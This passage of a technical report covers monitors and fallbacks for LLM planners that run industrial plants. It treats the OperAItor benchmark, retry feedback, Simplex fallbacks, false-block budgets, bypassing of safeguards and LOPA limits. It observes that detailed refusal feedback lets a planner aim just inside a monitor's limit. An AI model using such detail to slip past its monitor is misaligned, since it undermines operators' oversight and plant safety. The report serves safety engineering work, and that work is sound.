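Research on coding agents gives an idea of how much identical runs can vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs. It still varied at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness and which OperAItor used for its open models. A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If the plant scenarios were equally unpredictable,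 the standard deviation over 20 of them would be

$$1.5 \times \sqrt{500/20} = 7.5 \text{ points},$$

or one and a half plant stops. The real figure may be lower, because many of the scenarios seem to be either easy or nearly hopeless.

Ranking similar systems can take many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task. When they compared three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

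Repeating the OperAItor tests would not have been expensive, at least for GPT-5 nano. Its 100 event-driven runs cost $1.58 in model fees, so ten repetitions would have cost about $16, plus the computer time for the simulations.

### Conditions that favoured some monitors

The digital twin had a perfect model of the plant, and the simulated plant paused during each decision. A real digital twin would have neither advantage. On the event-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano took about two minutes per decision with the digital twin and eight seconds with no further check, but the slower configuration was not penalized for the delay.

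The gates also had advantages. Vyas and Mercangöz helped write the ADMIT white paper that describes the gates, so this was not an independent test. The plant-specific rule files also included the 20 test scenarios. Misra and colleagues say that results on the published cases do not show how the gates would perform on new ones, and they recommend that future versions keep some cases hidden from whoever sets up the rules.

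Before the planner proposes anything, OperAItor prepares a short brief with the suspected fault and the available remedies. An LLM wrote this brief in the gate configurations, but fixed rules may have written it in some of the others. Part of the gates' success could therefore come from a better brief rather than from their checks.

The planners were also weak by late-2026 standards, and GPT-5 nano ran with little reasoning. A stronger planner might make fewer mistakes for a monitor to catch, and some of those might be too rare to appear in 20 scenarios.

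Finally, the costs are assumptions. Vyas and Mercangöz assign a cost of $20,000 to every plant stop, which accounts for $360,000 of the $399,000 that the faults cost with no planner. The savings they report therefore mostly reflect the number of stops avoided. Every configuration with seven event-driven stops saved between $232,000 and $238,000, of which $220,000 came from avoiding 11 stops.

The assumed cost of $20,000 per stop can determine which monitor looks best. On the event-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano saved $265,000 with gates T0–T3 and $233,000 with no further check. Without the charges for stops, these savings shrink to about $5,000 and $13,000. The gates avoided two more stops, so they save more only if a stop costs more than about $4,000. A plant should use its own cost per stop before comparing savings to choose a check.

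### Choosing a check for a particular planner

Gates T0–T3 are a reasonable first candidate. They had or tied for the fewest stops in four of the five rows, and they need no model of the plant's physics. With GPT-5 nano on the event-driven schedule, they were also about four times as fast as the digital twin. They used 4.8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over the 20 scenarios, compared with 0.9 million for no further check. At GPT-5 nano's prices, the extra tokens cost little, and far less than writing and reviewing the rules for a real plant would.

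The leaking drum and the vent are stronger evidence for simulation than the totals are. Both failures involved permitted commands that caused harm in another part of the plant or later in the run. A plant could therefore simulate changes to setpoints and production rates, where such effects are likely, and let fixed rules approve a standby pump when the main one has failed. OperAItor did not test this combination, and its T0–T4 results show that adding a simulation to the gates can increase plant stops. The simulation should at least be able to approve an action that delays an unavoidable trip.

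The results give little support for using the planner's own model as the only judge. Using it this way reduced the number of stops by one in one row and increased it by two in each of two others. A different model with access to other measurements might do better, but OperAItor included no such configuration.

Operators choosing between these checks should test each one several times per scenario with their own planner and decision schedule, because the same gates that seemed to help Llama did not help Mistral. They should count plant stops and lost production rather than refusals. They should also include a run in which a simple rule starts the standby pumps, since a planner and monitor that can't outperform that rule are not worth installing.

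## What happens after the monitor refuses an action

A refusal stops a bad command from reaching the plant, but the problem the planner was meant to solve remains. Engineers have to decide in advance what happens next. The options, from mildest to most severe, are to let the planner try again, keep the last accepted settings, switch to a simpler controller, slow the line, ask an operator, or stop production. Each option, including the first two, is unsafe in some situations.

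### Letting the planner try again

A retry is safe if the plant can wait, and it uses only model calls and time. The number of retries depends partly on how much detail the refusal gives about why the monitor blocked the action.

In the predictive-filter example, an inlet flow of 100 litres a minute would have made the tank overflow two minutes later, because the valve closes slowly. If the monitor refuses the action without giving a reason, the planner has no way to determine whether the flow, the timing or the valve was the problem. Even if it correctly lowers the flow, in steps of 5 litres a minute, it reaches an acceptable value only on its fourth proposal, at 85. If the monitor instead returns "inlet: level reaches 1,030 litres, 30 above the limit", the planner can go straight to 85, because each litre a minute less reduces the total by two litres over the two minutes.

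Vyas and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback, but the evidence for it is limited. OperAItor's event-driven runs changed the feedback, the diagnosis and the decision schedule all at once, so the effect of the feedback alone can't be isolated.

Precise feedback also has a drawback, because it helps the planner aim just inside the limit. If the twin is as likely to underestimate as to overestimate, a plan predicted to end exactly at the limit will exceed it half the time. The limit in the message should therefore include a safety margin.

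Vyas and colleagues would cap how often the same kind of failure recurs, instead of the total number of attempts, which OperAItor sets at four. A planner that first breaks the level limit and then a rate limit may be making progress, but one that breaks the level limit three times is probably stuck, like the planner in the Petri-net example that kept proposing to heat during a hold. If a recovery needs a new operating mode and then new setpoints, the refusal should also identify the stage that failed, or the planner may abandon a good mode because of a bad setpoint.

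### How much time the planner has

A plant that is heading for a trip also limits the number of attempts. If a fault would stop the plant after time $T$, the number of attempts $n$ must satisfy

$$n \le \frac{T - t_d - t_f}{t_a},$$

where $t_d$ is the time needed to detect the fault, $t_f$ the time the fallback needs to take effect, and $t_a$ the time per attempt.

The fastest failure in OperAItor is the reflux pump failure, which stops the plant in 414 seconds (6.9 minutes) if there is no response. In a separate test by Vyas and Mercangöz, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault, partly because it waits for three abnormal samples in a row, half a minute apart. If confirmation takes the full two minutes and the fallback needs one minute, 234 seconds remain. Each attempt needs at least one model call, and a single call to one of the open models took 22 to 115 seconds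 on the researchers' hardware. That leaves time for two to ten attempts, not counting simulation time. With the slowest calls, a fixed limit of four attempts would take 460 seconds, which is longer than the time available.

A complete decision with the digital twin, including retries, took 118 seconds on average with GPT-5 nano and 405 seconds with Mistral 7B. Assuming two minutes for detection in every case, the time left before a plant stop would be:

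| Fault | From fault to plant stop | Left after a 118-second decision | Left after a 405-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump fails | 6.9 min | 2.9 min | **1.9 min too late** |
| Distillate pump fails | 12.4 min | 8.4 min | 3.7 min |
| Reflux drum leaks | 36 min | 32 min | 27 min |
| Bottoms pump fails | 39 min | 35 min | 30 min |
| Feed pump fails | 71 min | 67 min | 62 min |

The published results don't include these delays because the plant's clock was paused. If the clock had kept running, Mistral's decision could have come too late for the reflux pump.

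The estimate is rough because the averages cover all 20 scenarios, and a decision to start a standby pump may be quicker than most. The event-driven schedule could also react to the pump's own alarm instead of waiting for confirmation. But even if detection were instant, a 405-second decision would leave only nine seconds for the standby pump to restore the flow. Gates T0–T3 with GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds on average.

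### Keeping the last accepted settings

If the retries fail, the simplest fallback is to send no new command, as with OperAItor's judge and gates. The ordinary controllers continue to hold their setpoints. Sending no command does not reduce production at first and is safe if the plant is steady. It is also better than a harmful action, such as lowering the setpoint of the leaking drum.

Doing nothing isn't safe if a fault is already developing. In OperAItor, the plant stopped 18 times without a planner. On the event-driven schedule, four refusals could leave a fault uncorrected until another problem triggered a new decision. When the digital-twin configuration used a partial remedy, it scheduled another decision for ten minutes later. The other configurations would benefit from a similar timer after a failed decision.

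Holding the last accepted settings can also leave a sequence half finished. Suppose the planner has opened the tank's drain, and its next plan is to close the drain and turn on the heater. The level is too low for heating, so the monitor rejects the whole plan. The drain stays open and the tank empties. Engineers should therefore define a safe resting state for each stage of a procedure, which for this tank would be both valves closed and the heater off.

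### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* so that factories could upgrade their software without risking a shutdown. One of their examples is a line manager who refused an improved process because the last change to the control code had halted production. They demonstrated the idea by balancing an upright pendulum on a computer-controlled base, and invited audience members to insert bugs into the control program while it ran. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

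*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that the Boeing 777 uses the same principle. The aircraft's normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover the plant. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, state this as a condition on a set of plant states $S$. If the plant is in $S$ when the simple controller takes over, that controller can keep it there indefinitely. All of $S$ must also lie within the plant's safe limits $\Omega$:

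$$x(t_{\text{switch}}) \in S \subseteq \Omega$$

For the tank, the simple controller could be a rule that closes the inlet as fast as the valve allows, which reduces the flow by 50 litres a minute every minute. Whether this prevents an overflow depends on both the level and the flow:

| Inlet flow at the switch | Water that still enters | Highest safe level at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 litres/min | 0 litres | 1,000 litres |
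| 100 litres/min | 50 litres | 950 litres |
| 150 litres/min | 150 litres | 850 litres |
| 200 litres/min | 300 litres | 700 litres |

A monitor that switched whenever the level reached 950 litres would prevent an overflow at a flow of 100 litres a minute but not at 150. The monitor must also switch immediately if the planner's command would take the tank outside $S$ before the monitor's next decision.

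Simplex gives a command what Sha calls the "benefit of doubt" as long as the plant remains recoverable, so it blocks few sound actions but misses many incoherent ones. For example, it would allow a planner to drain an untested batch, because draining leaves the tank in a recoverable state. Simplex can replace a bad fallback, but not the checks on order, evidence and purpose.

Faults also change which states are recoverable. If the damaged inlet valve closes at only half its normal speed, a flow of 100 litres a minute lets in another 150 litres instead of 50, and the highest safe level drops from 950 to 850 litres. Switching at 900 litres would look safe, but the tank would still overflow. Wang and colleagues address this with a second trigger. Their software estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model and switches early if the difference is too large. The simple controller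 is also designed to tolerate disturbances up to a known size. However, Wang and colleagues assume that no sensor or actuator fails, and Vyas and Mercangöz class four of OperAItor's ten faults as such failures.

The simple controller must also act if the planner never answers. Sha gives the example of a fast but unverified sorting program. A timer starts when the program does, and if the program is late or its result is wrong, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. A plant could likewise give the planner a deadline, and run the timer and the simple controller on hardware that the planner can't affect.

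For a process plant, the simple controller might be a short list of rules, such as starting the standby pump when the main one fails and otherwise returning to the standard recipe. Performance is lower because fixed rules can't produce a remedy as unusual as the one for the leaking drum.

### Slowing the line

Running more slowly often gives people more time and puts less strain on failing equipment, but production falls in proportion. If OperAItor's plant ran at 70% of its normal rate for an hour, it would lose about 1.2 of its usual 4 tonnes of acetone.

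But slowing the line is a new action with its own effects. After the vent fault, for example, production cuts eventually stopped OperAItor's plant. Cutting the feed can also remove a source of cooling, because the reaction absorbs heat. For this reason, OperAItor's first pressure interlock turns off the heating but leaves the feed running. Slowing the line is therefore safest when engineers have already tested the slower rate under the same fault and prepared the setpoints for it.

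### Asking an operator

An operator can go and look at the tank, which neither the planner nor the monitor can do. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Under its voluntary guidance, humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. CISA also urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". It suggests building in points where a person must intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state.

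Asking an operator is safe only if there is time for an answer and a default if none comes. If the operator heard about the reflux-pump failure only after GPT-5 nano and the digital twin had finished, less than three minutes would remain to read the message, decide and act, and the pump would need part of that time to restore the flow. For the drum leak, half an hour would remain. For fast faults like the pump failure, the software should alert the operator as soon as it detects the fault, while the planner is still working.

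The message should give the operator the information needed to decide whether to approve the action. For the tank, it might read: "Refused: heater on. Level 22%, minimum 30%. Planner has classed the gauge as faulty. Check the sight glass. Heater stays off unless you approve within 10 minutes." This message states the proposed action, the limit it violates, the disputed fact, how to check it, and what happens if the operator doesn't respond. If a fault is developing, the message should also state when the plant is likely to trip. CISA suggests putting AI monitoring into the screens that operators already use, and warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

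An operator who has to approve every plan may stop reading them. In the tank example from the beginning, 470 of the 480 plans in a shift are sound, so someone who approved them all without looking would be right 98% of the time. If the operator saw only the plans that the monitor refused, there would be about 19 per shift, or one every 25 minutes. That leaves time to review each one, which is worthwhile because nearly half of the refusals would be mistakes.

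CISA warns that people may rely too heavily on AI, pay less attention to the plant and lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It gives no figures for how often operators approve plans by habit. A plant could measure this by mixing unsound plans into simulator training and counting how many the operators approve. Regular practice at running the plant by hand would help operators keep their manual skills, which several of the fallbacks depend on.

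### Stopping and starting again

A stop is the safest choice when no available action can keep the plant within its limits, as seemed to be the case in OperAItor's four condenser failures. A controlled stop in those cases would have avoided a demand on the safety instrumented system, but it would also have meant losing the rest of the run's production and paying to restart.

But stopping is not safe for all equipment. Sha and colleagues call equipment fail-safe if it causes no damage when it fails, and they want a safety controller for any equipment that isn't. A tank of water can stand idle with its valves closed and its heater off. If the tank instead holds a liquid that solidifies as it cools, the same stop could block the pipes, so the fallback would have to keep the heater running or empty the tank before shutting down.

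CISA wants AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". For every process that uses AI, plants should have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide how badly the AI must perform before they do so. They should also update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI's possible failures and explain how to bypass or replace it. On the tank, the threshold might be three decisions in an hour that end without an acceptable proposal. The planner would then stay disconnected until an engineer had found the cause.

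Reconnecting the planner also needs care. Sha and colleagues replace one controller with another in stages. The new controller first receives live data while its output goes only to a monitor, and it takes over once that output has settled. A planner could be reconnected in the same way, with the monitor checking its proposals and the plant carrying out none of them until an operator is satisfied.

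## How many false blocks a production line can tolerate

The mixing tank's planner submits 480 plans a shift. With 21 shifts a week, the monitor judges 10,080 plans, so even a low false-block rate can mean many interruptions. If nearly all the plans are sound, the counts are:

| False-block rate | False blocks per shift | False blocks per week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 504 |
| 1% | 5 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 |
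| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1 |

A line that can tolerate an average of one false block a week therefore needs a false-block rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, about 37% of weeks would have no false blocks and about 26% would have two or more by chance, so one bad week does not justify loosening the monitor.

The limit on false blocks applies to the whole monitor, and any one of its checks can block a plan. If a line processes 10,000 plans a week and each of five checks wrongly blocks one plan in 10,000, the line gets five false blocks a week, assuming the errors fall on different plans. To keep the total to one a week, each check can wrongly block only one plan in 50,000. If each plan contains four actions and the checks evaluate every action separately, the limit for each check is one error in 200,000 evaluations.

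### Why most refusals can be false

The share of refusals that are false, nearly half in the first tank example, changes with the planner's error rate. Let $b$ be the share of plans that are incoherent, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the false-block rate. Then

$$\text{share of refusals that are false} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}.$$

For a monitor that catches 95% of incoherent plans and wrongly refuses 1% of sound ones, a week looks like this:

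| Incoherent plans | Correct refusals | False blocks | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 100 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 101 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 101 | 99% |

The monitor is the same in all three rows. As the planner improves, correct refusals become rarer while false ones stay at about 100 a week, so operators have less reason to believe any single refusal. If the false-block rate were one in 10,000, only about 10% of refusals in the middle row would be false.

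Factories already deal with false alarms from the cameras and sensors that inspect circuit boards. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) analysed nine days of data from a real line that made 15,387 boards with about 6 million soldered pins. The machines flagged about 0.4% of the pins, and a human inspector judged only 4% of those defective. That would put the false-positive rate below 0.4%, even though 96% of the flags were false. The 4% is somewhat uncertain because another passage in the paper describes it as the share of flagged pins that a second machine also found faulty.

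Siemens' *Using AOI false call reduction software increases first pass yield* describes a plant in Rastatt, Germany, where inspection machines flagged 40% of boards and 97.5% of those flags were false. Of every 1,000 boards, 390 were flagged falsely and ten correctly. False flags made up almost the same share of all flags on the other line, but there they affected under 0.4% of pins, compared with 39% of boards at Rastatt. Part of this difference comes from counting boards instead of pins, since a board with hundreds of pins has hundreds of chances to be flagged. The case study promotes Siemens' own software, so its account of the improvement calls for some caution.

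Accuracy, the share of a monitor's verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of both false blocks and missed incoherent plans, because a monitor that accepts everything is right almost every time if incoherent plans are rare. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, criticise earlier inspection research for relying on accuracy. They required software that filters out false flags to cut manual review by at least 40% while letting through at most 1% of real defects, which they describe as realistic shop-floor requirements. They also object to choosing a threshold on the same data used to report the results, because a factory has to fix its threshold before the next boards arrive. A monitor's false-block rate likewise needs to be measured on data that was not used to choose its threshold.

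A second check on each refusal can reduce false blocks. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a project that added one to a defect detector and raised its F1 score, which combines precision and detection, from 46% to 78%. According to the paper, filtering too aggressively may also suppress genuine defects. If a second check on the tank overturned 90% of false refusals and 5% of correct ones, false blocks would fall from 101 a week to ten, and detection would fall from 95% to about 90%. A second check would suit refusals based on a suspicion score, but not those issued by a fixed rule.

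### When a refusal is worth its cost

To decide whether to refuse a particular plan, the monitor can compare the expected cost of each verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan is incoherent, given the results of all the checks. $C_F$ is the cost of a false block and $C_M$ the cost of a missed action. Accepting the plan costs $p\,C_M$ on average, and refusing it costs $(1-p)\,C_F$. Refusal is cheaper when

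$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Suppose a false block makes the line run slowly and costs $2,000, while a missed action ruins a batch and damages equipment, at a cost of $200,000. The threshold is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 200{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

At these costs, the monitor should block a plan that has a 2% chance of being incoherent, because accepting it would cost $4,000 on average and blocking it would cost $1,960.

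The formula assumes that a correct refusal costs nothing. If the line has to slow down whether the refusal is right or wrong, the threshold becomes $C_F/C_M$, which is also about 1% here. The two thresholds differ meaningfully only when $C_F$ and $C_M$ are closer together.

A monitor can therefore pay for itself even if most of its refusals are wrong. In the row with 0.1% incoherent plans, false blocks cost about $201,000 a week, but correct refusals prevent about $1.9 million in losses. With 0.01% incoherent plans, false blocks cost $202,000 and correct refusals save $192,000, because a refusal has a 0.94% chance of being right, just below the threshold. A monitor that saves money can thus start to lose it if the planner improves.

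The costs also differ between actions. Suppose the main pump has failed and the planner proposes to start the standby. Wrongly refusing could stop the plant, at a cost of $20,000 if the figure that OperAItor's developers assumed is right. Starting the pump unnecessarily might cost $500. The threshold for this command would be

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 500} \approx 98\%,$$

so the monitor should accept it unless it is almost certainly a mistake. A single threshold for all commands would be too lax for some and too strict for others.

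All these dollar amounts are assumptions. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists what a false activation can cause, including lost production, stress on equipment, and hazards while the system is being restored. A plant's own estimate of downtime cost is much better than an industry average, because an hour's stop may cost almost nothing if the next machine has a full buffer of material, but a great deal if the stop spoils a batch.

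The cost rule applies only to economic loss. If $C_M$ included a price for an injury, a large enough gain in production could justify accepting a dangerous plan. Plans must first meet limits based on injury risk, and the cost rule can then help choose among those that do.

### Separate budgets for retries and line stops

The cost of a false block depends mostly on the fallback. If the monitor quietly returns the plan and the planner submits a better one a few seconds later, production may not suffer at all. With the cost of a missed action still at $200,000, the thresholds for different responses might be:

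| Response to a suspicious plan | Assumed cost if the plan was sound | Use it when the chance of incoherence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent retry | $2 | 0.001% |
| Operator review | $50 | 0.025% |
| Slower running | $2,000 | 1% |
| Line stop | $20,000 | 9% |

A 0.5% chance that a plan is incoherent justifies a retry or an operator's attention, but not a slowdown. The table compares each response only with accepting the plan, and assumes that the response prevents the loss. A retry may not prevent it, because the planner can submit another bad plan that the monitor accepts. A low threshold for retries therefore makes sense only if the plant also limits the number of attempts.

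A single refusal rate does not show these differences. A monitor that causes 500 silent retries and four line stops a week has the same 5% refusal rate as one that causes four retries and 500 stops. For safety instrumented systems, Lundteigen and Rausand similarly distinguish between spurious operation, where one component acts without cause, a spurious trip of a whole safety function, and a spurious shutdown of the process. On the tank, the equivalents would be a check that wrongly fails a plan, a monitor that wrongly refuses it, and a line that stops as a result.

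How many retries turn into stops depends on why the monitor refuses. Suppose it wrongly refuses 5% of sound proposals, and the line stops after four refusals in a row. If the four errors are independent, the expected number of stops is

$$10{,}080 \times 0.05^4 \approx 0.06 \text{ per week},$$

or about one every 16 weeks. But if the plant diagram lacks the new standby pump, the monitor will refuse every command to start it. If just one in 100 false refusals has a lasting cause like this, the line stops about five times a week. Finding and fixing those causes would do far more for production than reducing the total number of refusals.

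A plant could set a budget for each kind of event. For the tank, it might look like this:

| Event caused by a false block | Budget | Share of plans | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent retry | 500 a week | 5% | $1,000 |
| Operator review | 21 a week (one a shift) | 0.2% | $1,050 |
| Slower running | 1 a week | 0.01% | $2,000 |
| Line stop | 1 a year | 1 in 524,000 | $385 |

The total is about $4,400 a week. These limits are only examples, but their spread is realistic. A false-block rate that is harmless for retries would be ruinous for stops. Conformal calibration, described earlier, can help choose a threshold for each row, although the strictest rows would need an impractical number of sound cases.

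### What alarm and trip standards measure

Plants already have benchmarks for unwanted alarms and shutdowns, but none of them measures the rate of false blocks. The main alarm documents are ISA-18.2, an American standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets. In steady operation, an operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover. More than two alarms in ten minutes counts as poor. During an upset, the target is at most ten alarms in any ten minutes.

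*Chemical Engineering*, a trade magazine, gives a consistent ceiling of 12 alarms an hour over the long term. Many plants have struggled to meet these targets. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 consoles in the refining and petrochemicals industry, about a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes and another quarter averaged one to two. Those results are two decades old, and the IChemE table is based on an older edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* than the 2024 one, so a plant should check the current figures.

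The alarm targets are meant to protect the operator's attention. They cover every alarm, true or false, and don't measure lost production. At one alarm every ten minutes, an operator gets 48 in a shift. If it announced every refusal, a monitor with a 10% false-block rate would use the whole allowance, and one with a 1% rate would use a tenth of it. An acceptable alarm rate could therefore still mean a hundred or a thousand times as many interruptions to the line as a budget of one false block a week allows. The upset target is more restrictive. If a fault makes the monitor refuse every plan for ten minutes, its ten messages fill the allowance just when the operator needs the other alarms. The software should combine repeated refusals into one message.

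The closest measure for line stops is the spurious-trip rate, or how often a safety function acts when it isn't needed. Ye (2020) explains in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, requires a maximum rate for each safety function but leaves the plant to specify the number. Ye says safety engineers often overlook this requirement because they concentrate on whether the function will work when needed.

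The rate depends heavily on how many sensors must agree. Suppose each sensor falsely signals danger $\lambda$ times a year, a repair takes time $T$, and a fraction $\beta$ of the false signals affect all sensors at once. Ye's formulas give

$$\text{either of two sensors: } 2\lambda, \qquad \text{any two of three: } 6(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda.$$

If a sensor gives one false signal in ten years, $\beta$ is 10% and a repair takes a day, a system that trips on either of two sensors will trip falsely about once in five years. A system that requires signals from two of three sensors will trip falsely about once in 100 years. Nearly all of those remaining false trips come from shared failures, represented by the term $\beta\lambda$.

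A monitor could likewise require two checks to agree before it stops the line. If each wrongly refuses 1% of sound plans and their errors are independent, both refuse the same sound plan one time in 10,000, or about once a week. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, such as the same wrong reading, that rises to about 11 times a week. Requiring agreement also lets more incoherent plans through. If each check catches 95% of them and the misses are independent, both checks catch only about 90%. The method works only for checks that look for the same problem, since a rate-limit check can't confirm that a laboratory sample is missing.

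The spurious-trip example also shows how strict a limit on line stops would have to be. One false stop in ten years is one in about 5.2 million of the tank's plans. Safety systems accept some false trips in order to fail safely, and *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that this design can make them prone to untimely interruptions. A monitor that refuses every plan when a reading is missing has the same weakness, but it makes a decision every minute.

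None of these standards sets a false-block rate for an AI planner, so the plant has to work out its own. The alarm targets can limit how many refusals operators see, and specifying a spurious-trip rate is a good model for line stops.

### When staff switch off the protection

These calculations assume that the monitor stays on. Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust, and that staff may then bypass a safety function temporarily or permanently. Each restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake. The IChemE guidance similarly warns that operators get into the habit of ignoring alarms when a stable plant produces too many. At the Rastatt plant, the head of process and technology told Siemens that tired inspectors became more likely to approve a faulty board. All three are judgements from experience, and none includes measurements of how false alarms affect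 bypassing.

The best figures on bypassing come from machine guards, such as doors that stop a machine when someone opens them. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022 for *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. On average, they estimated that staff had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines (17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently). The estimate was 39.6% for wood and metal companies and 22.4% for the chemical industry.

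An older study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), found a similar problem by surveying about a thousand specialists and examining about 200 machines in metalworking plants. In the full German report, available from DGUV, 940 respondents put the share of bypassed protective devices at just under 37%. An English DGUV press release gives the figure as a share of machines instead. The 37% is not directly comparable with the newer survey's 27%, because it covers devices in one industry, while the newer figure covers machines in many.

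Both figures are respondents' estimates rather than counts, and the newer survey recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media. The figures cover all guards that hinder work, such as a door that blocks the view of a tool, not only guards that stop a machine without cause. They therefore don't indicate how many plants would switch off an AI monitor. They do show that bypassing is common even where a guard protects people from serious injury, and the reasons for it would also apply to a monitor.

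In 2006, about 43% of the reasons given for defeating guards concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average. In 69% of the cases where staff had disabled a guard for a particular task, they left it disabled when the machine went back to automatic operation. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which staff most often defeat guards. A monitor that blocks more sound plans during a fault would therefore tempt staff most to bypass it during work for which they already often defeat guards.

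About half of the DGUV respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Companies that tolerated the practice had defeated safeguards on an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at other companies. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes bypassing, because companies with badly designed machines may have more of both.

Design also affects how often staff defeat a safeguard. Respondents said that staff defeated light barriers and similar devices much less often than movable guards, and DGUV explains that people find them less of a hindrance. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a report on British research into computer-controlled machine tools, also identifies poor design as a major influence. This suggests that a monitor's refusals should be quick to understand and appeal. The alarm standards allow an operator to "shelve"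 a nuisance alarm, or hide it temporarily. A plant could offer a similar override for one check and one type of command, with a log entry and automatic expiry, so that staff don't have to disconnect the whole monitor to start one pump. It should not offer an override for checks that protect people.

Bypassing can turn a stricter monitor into a weaker one. Suppose a strict monitor catches 99% of incoherent plans but causes so many false blocks that staff switch it off 10% of the time. It then catches only

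$$0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 89\%$$

of them, fewer than a 95% monitor that stays on. The real loss could be larger, because staff are most likely to switch it off during a fault, when the planner is also more likely to make mistakes. A plant should therefore record how long each check is out of service and include that time when it calculates the monitor's missed-action rate.

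## How many missed actions are tolerable, and what testing can show

A missed action can spoil a batch or injure someone, and these outcomes need separate limits. If one plan in 1,000 is incoherent, the mixing tank's planner produces about 526 incoherent plans a year. A plant that can tolerate losing 26 batches a year could accept a monitor that misses 5% of them. It could also use the cost threshold from the previous section to accept more misses in return for fewer false blocks. The cost rule doesn't apply to injuries, so their limit has to come from a maximum tolerable injury rate.

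The miss rates for hazardous plans and for all incoherent plans also need separate measurements. If one plan in a million could injure someone, hazardous plans make up about one in 1,000 of the incoherent ones. Missing every hazardous plan would then raise a monitor's overall miss rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Multiplying the layers

Process engineers usually set such limits with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often a dangerous situation begins and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails to stop it.

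Say the tank now holds acetone, and a heater running in the vapour above the liquid could start a fire. Below the monitor there is one safety function, a separate level switch that cuts the heater's power. The frequency of fires caused by the planner is then

$$F = N \cdot h \cdot m \cdot s,$$

where $N$ is the number of plans a year, $h$ the share that are hazardous, $m$ the probability that the monitor misses a hazardous plan, and $s$ the probability that the safety function fails when needed. One plan a minute makes 525,600 a year, so with one in a million hazardous, $N \cdot h$ is 0.53 a year, or about one hazardous plan every two years. If the safety function fails once in 100 demands and the target is at most one fire in 10,000 years, the monitor may miss at most

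$$m \le \frac{0.0001}{0.53 \times 0.01} \approx 1.9\%.$$

This limit is generous in two ways. First, it allots the whole target to the planner, although a wiring fault or an operator's mistake could start the same fire. If the planner gets only a tenth of the target, the limit falls to 0.19%. Second, it ignores retries. Over four hazardous attempts, a monitor that independently misses each one with probability 1.9% would let at least one through 7.4% of the time. Retries therefore have to count as separate plans in $N$ and $h$.

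### The tenfold cap for ordinary control equipment

A monitor that misses 1.9% of hazardous plans reduces the risk about 53-fold, but a plant probably can't claim that much. The IEC 61511 standard allows the basic control system to count as a protective layer, but only for a risk reduction of at most 10-fold, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing member of the American committee for this standard, explains the rule clause by clause in a Kenexis podcast.

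The clause covers control systems and doesn't mention AI monitors. But a monitor that runs on ordinary plant computers, without the design and testing the standard requires for safety equipment, could hardly deserve more credit than the controllers beside it. Marszal lists further conditions for even the tenfold credit: the layer must be designed for the specific hazard and independent of its cause, and the plant must test and document it, protect it from tampering, and control changes to it.

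With the monitor's miss rate set at 10%, the tank no longer meets its target:

| Monitor's miss rate | Demands on the safety function | Fires with a safety function that fails 1 time in 100 | Safety function needed for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
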